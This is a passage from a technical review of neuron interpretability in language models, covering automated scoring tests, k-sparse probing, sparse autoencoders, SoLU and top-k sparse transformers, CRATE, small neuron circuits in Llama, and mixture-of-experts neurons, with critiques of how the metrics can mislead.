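The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. If the description fits a share c of the active passages and wrongly fits a share f of the silent ones, the score is

$$\frac{c+(1-f)}{2}$$

A score of 0.8 sounds high, but with no false alarms it means that the description fits only 60% of the active passages.

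This test is a form of detection, one of four common tests. In the table, AUC is the probability that the scorer ranks a random active example above a random silent one.

| Test | Task for the language model | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the unit | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked words are ones that activate the unit | Accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
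| Simulation | Predict the unit's activation on every token | Correlation with the true activations | 0 |
| Purity | Rate how well each passage fits the description | Average precision, which is high if the passages that fit have the strongest activations | Share of passages that fit |

The fuzzing prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a description about the "tight end" position in American football. One example marks the words "tight end", while another marks "about" and "men", which are unrelated to the description.

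Scores for individual units are unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated all four tests on SAEs, changing one part of the procedure at a time. For simulation scores on a small model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. On most of the tests, the ten best units from two random draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Averages were steadier. Across four collections of text, the small model's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, though its mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Comparing two models' averages on the same text is therefore safer than comparing individual neurons.

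### Looking for a concept in a few neurons

Automated interpretability tries to find the meaning of a given neuron. Researchers can also start with a concept and use k-sparse probing to find the neurons that represent it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used this method to search for over 100 concepts, such as French text and Python code, in seven language models.

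To probe for French, a researcher labels passages as French or not French and records every neuron's activation on them. The simplest way to rank the neurons is by the difference between their mean activations on the two groups:

$$d_i=\left|\,\overline{h_i}(\text{French})-\overline{h_i}(\text{not French})\,\right|$$

The researcher keeps the k neurons with the largest differences in means, fits a classifier on only those neurons, and tests it on new passages. The k best individual neurons may not make the best combination. Gurnee and colleagues also tried slower methods that shortlist neurons by difference in means, then search the shortlist for the best combination.

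Comparing accuracy across values of k shows how concentrated the concept is. If one neuron reaches 95% accuracy and 20 neurons reach 96%, nearly all the information is available in one neuron. If one neuron reaches only 70% while 20 reach 96%, the concept is spread over several.

Gurnee and colleagues mainly report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of passages labelled French that are French) with recall (the share of French passages that the classifier finds):

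$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A neuron that fires on all 100 French passages in a test set and on 100 passages of computer code has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67 as a detector of French. Low precision can mean that a neuron is polysemantic, as here, or that it represents something broader than French. But if the test set contains only French and English, the same neuron gets a perfect score. A good result with k = 1 therefore shows that one neuron is enough to detect the concept, but not that the neuron represents nothing else. Gurnee and colleagues accept that conclusive claims about monosemanticity "remain methodologically out of reach".

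### Blinded human ratings

People can also judge whether the passages that activate a neuron have one thing in common. Raters who expect sparse neurons to be clearer may judge them more generously, so researchers usually mix neurons from both models in random order and hide which model each came from. A rater may still recognize a sparse neuron because it fires on so few words.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) inspected 20 random neurons from a model with a top-k rule, at several levels of activation, and found a specific concept for each. They don't report an equivalent figure for a dense model, so it is hard to tell how lenient their judgement was.

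### How sparsity can raise a score

A hypothetical neuron fires strongly on recipes, legal citations and Korean text, which together make up 1% of passages, and weakly on another 4%, with no pattern. Its description lists all three triggers, and the scorer applies the description perfectly. A top-k rule then removes the weak activations.

| Neuron | Passages that activate it | Active test passages with a trigger | Score |
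|---|---|---|---|
| Before the top-k rule | 5% | 10 of 50 | 60% |
| After the top-k rule | 1% | 50 of 50 | 100% |

The higher score reflects a real improvement, since the description now covers everything the neuron does. But the neuron still has three unrelated meanings, and the score cannot show this because a description that lists several concepts can score as well as one that names a single concept.

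The choice of test passages can affect the score almost as much. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina selected active passages in proportion to their activation strength. If the weak activations are a tenth as strong as the others, this method would select about 36 passages with a trigger, and the score would be 86% instead of 60% with the neuron unchanged.

A balanced test also barely penalizes descriptions that are too broad, especially for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires only on French recipes, which make up 0.1% of passages, and another 2% of passages are recipes in other languages. The description "recipes" is wrong about only 2% of the passages that don't activate the neuron, so it scores 99%. Yet in ordinary text, about 95% of the passages that fit the description would not activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes checking whether a score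 falls when a description becomes too broad or too narrow. One of its tests randomly deletes half the labels for the correct concept. A balanced test would detect this change, because a perfect score would fall to 75%, but it would barely detect the excess breadth in the recipe example.

K-sparse probing has a different weakness. It picks the best neurons in a layer, so a wider layer can score higher by chance. If one random direction in 10,000 happens to separate French from other text, a layer of 2,000 neurons has an 18% chance of containing one, while a layer of 70,000 would contain about seven. Testing on new passages does not remove this advantage, because such a neuron would separate French from other text there too. Sparse models often have very wide layers, so they may do better at k = 1 even if training has not produced a neuron dedicated to the concept.

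These biases can also favour dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored descriptions of single weights first on the text used to write them and then on new text. Dense models' scores fell further on the new text because more of their apparent successes were accidental.

### Scoring without reading the description

The way researchers build a test can also reveal the correct answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE units. In 91.3% of the active examples, the strongest activation was on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

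Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. If the silent examples were instead marked at random positions, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%. There is also little sign that the language models used the rule as a shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it was wrong.

Another rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 96.9%. This could affect comparisons between sparse and dense models, because the number of marks depends on how many tokens activate a unit. A simple check is to give the scorer a different unit's description. When Chen did this on text without the position cue, one open model's simulation score fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so the model must have been using the descriptions.

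### Random networks and random directions

If high scores are evidence that a model has learned meaningful features, a model with random weights should score much lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 units per SAE with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores at every layer tested. The scores differed more in smaller models.

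As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The random networks' high scores therefore seem to come from the text itself. Most words are rare, and a random network still maps each word to a consistent vector that an SAE can pick out.

Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each unit's activations over the vocabulary to see whether the units were simple word detectors. A unit that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that units there are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

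Defenders of SAEs replied that this explains the result. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that single-token units are the easiest to score, because "activates on this token" is a simple rule to apply. Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights in their one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token units but could not make much sense of the others, and their automated scores did separate the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can fail to show what extra SAEs learn from trained models, not that they learn nothing extra.

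Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each unit fires, and its decoder holds the direction that the unit adds. They compared a fully trained SAE with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder was frozen at random values, or in which the decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points.

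The SAE with nearly random decoder directions scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. In single-unit probing, the best restricted version averaged 0.69 and the trained SAE averaged 0.72. The paper attributes the strong probing results to the SAE's size, which gave the probe 73,728 units to choose from.

The automated result is weaker evidence than it appears. The test measures whether a description predicts when a unit fires, but the encoder determines when a unit fires, and it was still trained. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7. "Nearly random" also overstates how random the decoder directions were, because training could move them until their cosine similarity with their starting point fell to 0.8. A direction that moved that far could have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned feature at right angles to its starting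 point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fully trained SAEs also significantly outperformed the restricted versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-unit probing.

The equivalent control for a sparse MLP layer is an untrained copy of the model with the same width and top-k rule. If the untrained copy's neurons score nearly as well, the trained model's score may mostly reflect rare words and the top-k rule.

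### What a fair comparison needs

A higher score for a sparse model is good evidence of clearer neurons only if the comparison rules out these other explanations. Both models need the same test text, describer and scorer, as well as controls with shuffled descriptions and random weights. Several further conditions matter:

- The models should predict text equally well and have layers of the same width. It is hard to match both loss and width, since a dense model usually predicts better than a sparse one of the same width. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina therefore used two dense models, one matched for loss and one for width, and their sparse model scored higher than both.
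- The test should cover the full range of activations, with separate scores for strong and weak ones.
- Causal tests should check what a neuron does as well as when it fires. In *Sparse Transformer*, forcing a neuron associated with hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely as the next word and unrelated verbs more likely. Tests that switch off every neuron outside a small group are harder to compare, because they remove at most eight active neurons per layer from that sparse model on each token but may remove thousands from a dense one.
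- Researchers should report how much of the model's computation the scored neurons perform. If 10 of a layer's 8,192 neurons fire on every token, a random sample of 100 has only about a 12% chance of including any of them. Sampling neurons in proportion to their contribution to the layer's output would make such neurons much harder to miss, though the score would still say nothing about the attention layers.

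## Do neurons in sparser MLP layers mean one thing?

Sparser MLP activations can make neurons easier to describe, at least in models designed for this purpose. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) raised the share of neurons that appeared to have a single meaning from about 35% to 60%, except in its largest model. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov and colleagues) found a clear improvement in a much smaller model, where only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can fire on a token. Some of the improvement in *Softmax Linear Units* may come from features that the raters could no longer see, and neither design saves computation. Clearer neurons also don't always come with sparser activations, and even ordinary models contain small sets of neurons that control particular predictions.

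### An activation function that makes neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, changed the activation function. With GELU, each neuron's value depends only on its own input. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each input by a softmax, so each value depends on the whole layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here x is the list of the layer's pre-activations. If four neurons have pre-activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first outputs about 3.8. If all four have a pre-activation of 1, each outputs 0.25. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. The small values are almost never exactly zero, so engineers cannot use SoLU to skip computation.

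On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following the activation function with layer normalization, which rescales the layer's values to a standard mean and spread. With this addition, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size, from 1 layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

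Three of the researchers then rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

In the models with 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. The raters saw only 60 neurons from each model, but a gap of 25 points is unlikely to arise by chance at all four sizes. In the 64-layer model, 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary neurons passed, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance.

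Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes. If so, the ordinary 64-layer model should also have scored lower than the smaller ordinary models, but it scored about the same. The extra normalization accounts for part of the improvement at smaller sizes. A 16-layer model with the normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary 16-layer model and the SoLU one.

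SoLU helped most in the early layers, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress. They found three early neurons that fired on the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, a neuron fired on base64, an encoding that turns data into random-looking strings of letters and digits. Its firing made mixed-case fragments more likely as the next token and common English words less likely. This is stronger evidence than a list of passages that trigger the neuron, because its effect on the output also matches what triggers it.

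### Features hidden in weak activations

The normalization that restored performance may also have restored the features that SoLU suppressed. Layer normalization gives the same result if every value in the layer is multiplied by the same positive number, so the denominator of the softmax cancels out:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x))=\mathrm{LN}(x\odot e^{x})$$

The exponential still exaggerates differences between neurons on the same token, but when all the neurons are weak on a token, the output is no longer weak.

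For example, suppose a layer has eight neurons. Feature A gives the first neuron a pre-activation of 4 and the others 0. Feature B gives each of the first four neurons a pre-activation of 1 and the others 0. The first neuron then has these values:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 4 | 1 |
| After SoLU | 3.5 | 0.18 |
| After normalization | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The raters saw values like those in the middle row, where the neuron fires about 19 times as strongly on A as on B. The rest of the network receives values like those in the last row, where the value for B is more than a third of the value for A. A rater could conclude that the neuron represents only A, although the model also uses it for B.

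Elhage and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing strong and weak activations before and after normalization. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about body parts. After normalization, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. He sorted the examples informally and without blinding, and he did this for only one neuron, though he and his colleagues had the same impression from looking at others.

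The drop in performance without normalization fits this explanation, because suppressing features that the model needs should make its predictions worse. But this evidence is not conclusive, because normalization may also have helped by making training easier, which was the researchers' original reason for adding it.

They later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method, because strong activations reveal little about weak ones, especially in a model designed to make its strong activations clean. One rater, who was less willing than the others to ignore weak activations, found a larger benefit, passing about 20% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. But that rater also saw only the values before normalization. The ratings show that SoLU makes more features visible in single neurons, but not how much of the layer's computation those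 features account for.

### A model with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem with a top-k rule that keeps only the eight largest ReLU activations in each MLP layer. A normalization step can enlarge small activations, but it can't restore ones the rule has discarded. They trained a model with five layers and token vectors of width 256 on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Every 1,000 training steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired, and only 3.5% of neurons were dead at the end.

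They ran a detection test on 100 random neurons from this model and from each of three models without the top-k rule, using 20 examples per neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
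| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. If the scorer had no false positives, the descriptions fit about 73% of the active examples in the sparse model, 33% in the dense model of the same width and 21% in the dense model with the same loss. Width alone made little difference, since the intervals for the two larger dense models overlap. The dense models also use ReLU, so many of their neurons are probably inactive on any given token too. The comparison is therefore between the sparsity that emerged in training and a much stricter limit.

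The score depends mostly on strong activations, because the test favoured them. The published examples for 20 random neurons include some weak activations. One neuron fires most strongly on the phrase "made sure", and at a tenth of its peak strength it still fires on "made sure" and "double-check". Another fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. Its four weak examples are on the words "that", "in" and "it" (twice), none of them near a colon or dash. That neuron fires on 0.45% of tokens, more than four times the average for its layer. Even with eight active neurons, a description of a neuron's strong activations does not always fit its weak ones.

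Korznikov and colleagues trained and released 28 sparse models, one for each combination of seven widths and four limits on active neurons (8, 16, 32 or 64), but reported a score for only one. Scoring the others could show whether neurons become steadily easier to interpret as the limit is lowered, or whether a limit of 64 would have been low enough. All the models started from the same random seed, so comparing them can't show whether the neurons that still mix several meanings do so because of the particular starting weights.

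#### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

If each neuron has one function, a few neurons should be enough to explain a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on 16 prompts. They ranked neurons by their effect on the predicted word, switched them all off, then turned them back on one by one in ranked order until the word's probability reached 95% of its usual value.

For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". Some fired on individual words such as "something", others on a character's hunger, and others made "eat" more likely. Switching off only these 11 cut the word's probability to about a fifth. On 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12.

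More than one circuit may be enough for a prediction. In another prompt, three neurons could produce the word "mirror", but switching them off left the word with about 90% of its probability, so other neurons could produce it too. The circuits are also small partly because the design lets at most 40 neurons fire on a token across all five layers. Korznikov and colleagues give no circuit sizes for their dense models, so the median circuit size of 12 does not show how much the top-k rule helped.

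#### What the sparsity costs

Across their models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with a simple formula, where M is the number of neurons per dimension of the token's vector and K is the number that can fire:

$$\text{loss}=1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

Both exponents are small, but width matters more than K, the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets this. The paper concludes that very sparse models may be able to predict text as well as less sparse ones.

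The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match a dense model with 1,024. It has to compute all 8,192 pre-activations to find the eight largest, so its MLP layers do about four times as much arithmetic as the dense model's, even if it reads only eight output vectors. Korznikov and colleagues built the model to test interpretability methods and did not try to make it fast. They cite mixture-of-experts models as evidence that a network can be made much wider without a proportional increase in computation.

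#### Squeezing sparse neurons into a dense layer

They also used the model to observe how neurons become polysemantic. They trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer with 8,192, then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron fired.

About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of a typical sparse neuron's activity, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". Across the layer, a dense neuron's input and output vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a weighted average of the corresponding vectors of the sparse neurons whose patterns it combined, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the weights.

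The figure of 150 follows largely from the other numbers, since 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 dense neurons each come to 160 sparse neurons per dense neuron. The figure of 20 is more informative because it means each sparse neuron's pattern involved only about 2% of the dense layer's neurons. This is what superposition should look like when a layer has too few neurons. But the dense layer was copying one that was already sparse, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons in the same way.

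### Clearer neurons with denser activations

If sparsity were the main cause of clear neurons, a model with clearer neurons should usually have fewer active ones. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, found the opposite in CRATE, an architecture in which each layer carries out part of a mathematical procedure for finding sparse representations. In place of the usual MLP, it computes the neurons' values in two steps:

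$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\eta D^{\top}z-\eta\lambda\right)$$

$$a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(a_1+\eta D^{\top}(z-Da_1)-\eta\lambda\right)$$

Here z is the token's vector, D is a matrix with one column per neuron, and η and λ are small constants. The first step resembles an ordinary ReLU layer with a slightly raised threshold. The second step subtracts the part of z that the active neurons already account for, so a neuron's activation increases less if other neurons account for the same part. The block then outputs Da₂, so each neuron's output vector is the same as its input vector.

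Bai and Ma compared CRATE with GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, using versions of each with 1 to 12 layers. The table gives their simulation scores (the correlations between predicted and true activations) as percentages, with CRATE's score first in each cell.

| Layers | 64-token excerpts, strongest and random | 64-token excerpts, random only | 8-token excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
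| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 at every size except for the one-layer models, where GPT-2 scored much higher on all three tests. With 12 layers, the two scored nearly the same on two of the three tests. All the scores are low compared with the 100 that a perfect prediction would get, partly because Bai and Ma used small language models to write and test the descriptions.

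Yet the activations they scored were denser in CRATE than in GPT-2. They argue that this comparison is unfair to CRATE, because its activations form the layer's whole representation, while GPT-2 adds its MLP output to a dense residual stream. That may be a reasonable defence of the architecture, but the neurons with higher scores still fired more.

Other differences could explain CRATE's advantage. Its neurons compete to account for the input, and its 12-layer version has a third fewer parameters. It also predicts text less well. With three layers, its loss was 3.46 and GPT-2's was 3.11, so its perplexity was about 40% higher. Bai and Ma found that a half-trained CRATE scored lower on interpretability than a fully trained one, so worse predictions do not always make neurons clearer. But the half-trained model may not have learned clear features yet. The comparison also does not test the more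 relevant concern, which is whether CRATE represents fewer rare features than GPT-2.

Bai and Ma also trained SAEs on GPT-2's activations. The SAE units were the sparsest of the units tested, silent nearly 99% of the time. They scored higher than the neurons of either GPT-2 or CRATE on 8-token excerpts, but lower than CRATE's neurons on 64-token excerpts.

### Small circuits in ordinary models

Ordinary models also have small circuits, so the ones in the Sparse Transformer are weaker evidence that sparsity makes models easier to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a gated SiLU model in which only about half of the neuron values can be set to zero before accuracy suffers.

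Their main task was to choose the right form of a verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each neuron, Arora and colleagues estimated its effect on this preference by comparing the sentence x with a version x′ that has a singular subject:

$$\text{score}_i=\big(h_i(x)-h_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

Here h_i is the neuron's value and m is the model's preference for the correct verb. A neuron scores highly if its value changes with the subject and m is sensitive to that change. Ordinary gradients can be misleading in a deep network, so the researchers computed the gradient on a simplified copy of the model. For example, SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, and the copy treats the sigmoid's value as a constant.

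They kept the neurons with the highest scores and set every other neuron to its average value over the dataset. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the MLP layers were enough to restore nearly all of the model's preference. This circuit was about as small as one made of SAE units. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

Earlier studies had concluded that neurons give much larger circuits than SAEs do. One reason is that these studies measured the MLP layer's output coordinates instead of its neuron values. Features are more likely to line up with neurons than with output coordinates, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Switching to neuron values made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

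Matching an SAE is a fairly modest standard. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on a layer of their sparse model. The layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, so they could compare the SAE's directions with the true ones. On average, the cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

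The circuits from Llama and the Sparse Transformer are hard to compare directly. Llama's circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural, because setting the other neurons to their averages preserves what they do in the same way on every sentence. The Sparse Transformer's circuits have to produce the word with all other neurons set to zero. Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron separately at each position in the text. Still, their result shows that a tiny share of a model's neurons can control a prediction even if its activations aren't very sparse.

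#### A neuron can be useful in a circuit and still have two meanings

Some of the neurons in Llama's circuits have roles that are easy to describe. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the values of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the way their descriptions suggested. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron from the capital group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions.

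These tests cover only one task, so they don't show what else a neuron responds to. In the circuit for verbs, one neuron has positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Some of these pairs may be grammatically related. The automatic descriptions treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units, but a full description of the neuron would need to cover both.

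Some activation functions used to increase sparsity would rule out this kind of double meaning because they never give a neuron a negative value. These include ReLU and squared ReLU in an ungated layer and dReLU in a gated one, but not ReLU applied only to the gate. Even without negative values, a neuron could still respond positively to several unrelated things.

Arora and colleagues suggest that Llama's neurons form small circuits because architectures have been moving towards sparser MLP layers. They think gated MLPs may let a model hold more features while staying sparse. They did not test this, and Luo and colleagues found that gated SiLU models became denser with more training data, which gives some reason to doubt it.

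### How to test models made sparse for speed

None of these four studies measures how interpretable neurons are in a language model that engineers made sparse to save computation. SoLU leaves no exact zeros, the Sparse Transformer does more arithmetic than a dense model with the same loss, CRATE's activations are denser than GPT-2's, and Llama 3.1 is an ordinary model. A direct test would compare the neurons of an efficient sparse model with those of a matched dense one.

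The 1.5-billion-parameter models of Cetin and colleagues would be a good starting point because they include a ReLU model and a far sparser version trained with an L1 penalty. Researchers could score the interpretability of random neurons from both, and from a narrower, unpenalized model that predicts text as badly as the sparse one. Testing models trained with weaker penalties would show whether scores rise steadily as activity falls, and testing the version with revived neurons would show whether dead neurons affect the result.

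Removing weak activations can raise a neuron's score even if the neuron still responds to just as many unrelated things, so raters should also count those things. The count should fall if the L1 penalty separates features.

Converted models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can examine the same neuron before and after conversion. When Mirzadeh and colleagues converted Falcon 7B to ReLU, they mostly turned tiny negative values into exact zeros. This probably didn't separate many features that shared a neuron, but researchers could check by comparing each neuron's strongest and weakest positive activations.

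The choice of test matters more for models with squared ReLU, such as Nemotron-H-8B. A test that picks examples in proportion to how strongly they activate a neuron would include fewer weak ones after squaring, so the neuron could score higher even though it fires on the same tokens. Scoring the values before they are squared would avoid this.

Even a careful test of these models might not reproduce the Sparse Transformer's result, because the Sparse Transformer's MLP layers are unusually wide. They have 32 neurons for every dimension of the token's vector, while those of most Gemma 3 models have four. The 11-billion-parameter T5 has 64 and uses ReLU, so it has both width and emergent sparsity, though it wasn't designed to be interpretable. Comparing its neurons with those of T5-Base, which has four per dimension, would be a simple first test of whether width and sparsity together are enough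 to make neurons interpretable. However, any difference could also arise because the larger model predicts text better.

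## Are the experts and neurons of mixture-of-experts models more interpretable?

When researchers test how well single neurons match a concept, neurons in mixture-of-experts models score higher than neurons in dense models, and they score highest in models that run a small fraction of their experts. This is the most direct evidence that sparsity adopted for efficiency also makes neurons easier to interpret, but the test's choice of tokens and experts could explain much of the difference. Whole experts are harder to interpret than neurons. Some have a role that is easy to describe, but a typical expert seems to handle many unrelated kinds of text. Layers redesigned for interpretability have units that are easier to interpret on some tests, but the most interpretable design is much worse at predicting text than a standard mixture of experts.

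### Looking for concepts in expert neurons

Herbst and colleagues applied k-sparse probing, which predicts a concept from only k neurons, to six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 properties of LaTeX (such as whether a token is in a denominator), 20 properties of code and 10 of text in general (such as whether a token contains a capital letter). For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons from each layer of the dense models and each expert of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best layer or expert for each concept.

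Probes that used a single neuron often came close to a perfect F1 score on the experts but did much worse on the dense models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons, which suggests that the dense models spread these concepts across more neurons. The experts did better in all four groups of concepts.

Most of these comparisons matched models by the number of parameters they use per token, so the mixture-of-experts models had more parameters in total. To check whether this explained the result, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, with OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion. OLMoE still did better. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts per token, scored noticeably higher than Mixtral, which runs 25%. They conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more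 monosemantic, so the trend towards running a smaller fraction of experts is also making models more interpretable.

### How the test could favour experts

Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, because they wanted to measure how the expert represents a concept after this first, coarse sorting. But the sorting can also change the share of positive examples, and they do not describe any rebalancing afterwards.

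Suppose 90% of the tokens routed to an expert are LaTeX denominators, the concept being probed. A probe that ignores the neurons and always answers yes has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95. In a dense model, where half the tokens are positive, the same probe scores only 0.67. Choosing the best expert for each concept favors experts with a high share of positive tokens. A high score might then show that the router detects the concept, even if no single neuron does.

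Evaluating a neuron only on the tokens routed to its expert also hides misses. If an expert receives a tenth of all French tokens and one of its neurons fires on all of those, the neuron's measured recall is 1, even though it contributes nothing on the other 90% of French tokens. False alarms are less of a problem, because a neuron in an unselected expert can't affect the output.

Choosing the best of many experts can also raise scores by luck. Herbst and colleagues mention no separate data for this choice, so they seem to have chosen experts by the same test scores they report. The table shows how much this could raise the best score if every probe were really 80% accurate, made independent errors and received an even share of the tokens.

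| Model | Active-expert fraction | Layers or experts to choose from | Test tokens for each | Likely best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 313 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Luck alone would therefore make models with sparser routing look better. The real effect is probably smaller, because some experts are more accurate than others for reasons other than luck. The number of neurons is less likely to explain the gap between Qwen3 and Mixtral, because their totals are similar, at about 4.7 million and 3.7 million.

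The comparison with OLMo-7B doesn't solve either problem, because OLMoE's probes still used filtered tokens and had far more experts to choose from. A fairer test would keep all the tokens, count a neuron as zero whenever its expert is not selected, and use separate data to choose which expert to probe. It could also report the score of a probe that uses no neurons. If the experts still scored much higher, this would be strong evidence that their neurons are easier to interpret.

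### Less superposition in toy experts

Toy models give some independent reason to expect less superposition in experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adapted Elhage and colleagues' network, which compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. The dense version compressed 100 features into 20 numbers. The mixture-of-experts versions divided the same 20 numbers among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with a router choosing which experts to use for each input.

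They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e}p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here W^e is the matrix of expert e, m is the number of dimensions in each expert, k is the number of experts selected, and p_e measures how often the router uses expert e. ‖W^e‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the expert's feature directions, which is roughly the number of features the expert represents. An expert that represents eight features in five dimensions has 1.6 features per dimension. Any value above 1 means that features share dimensions.

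The dense network had the most superposition, and networks with more experts had less. Features stored in different experts can't interfere with each other, and the networks with experts tended to store about as many features as they had dimensions. The dense network stored more features and reconstructed the inputs better. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. As with the L1 penalty in the earlier toy networks, some of the reduction in superposition came from representing fewer features.

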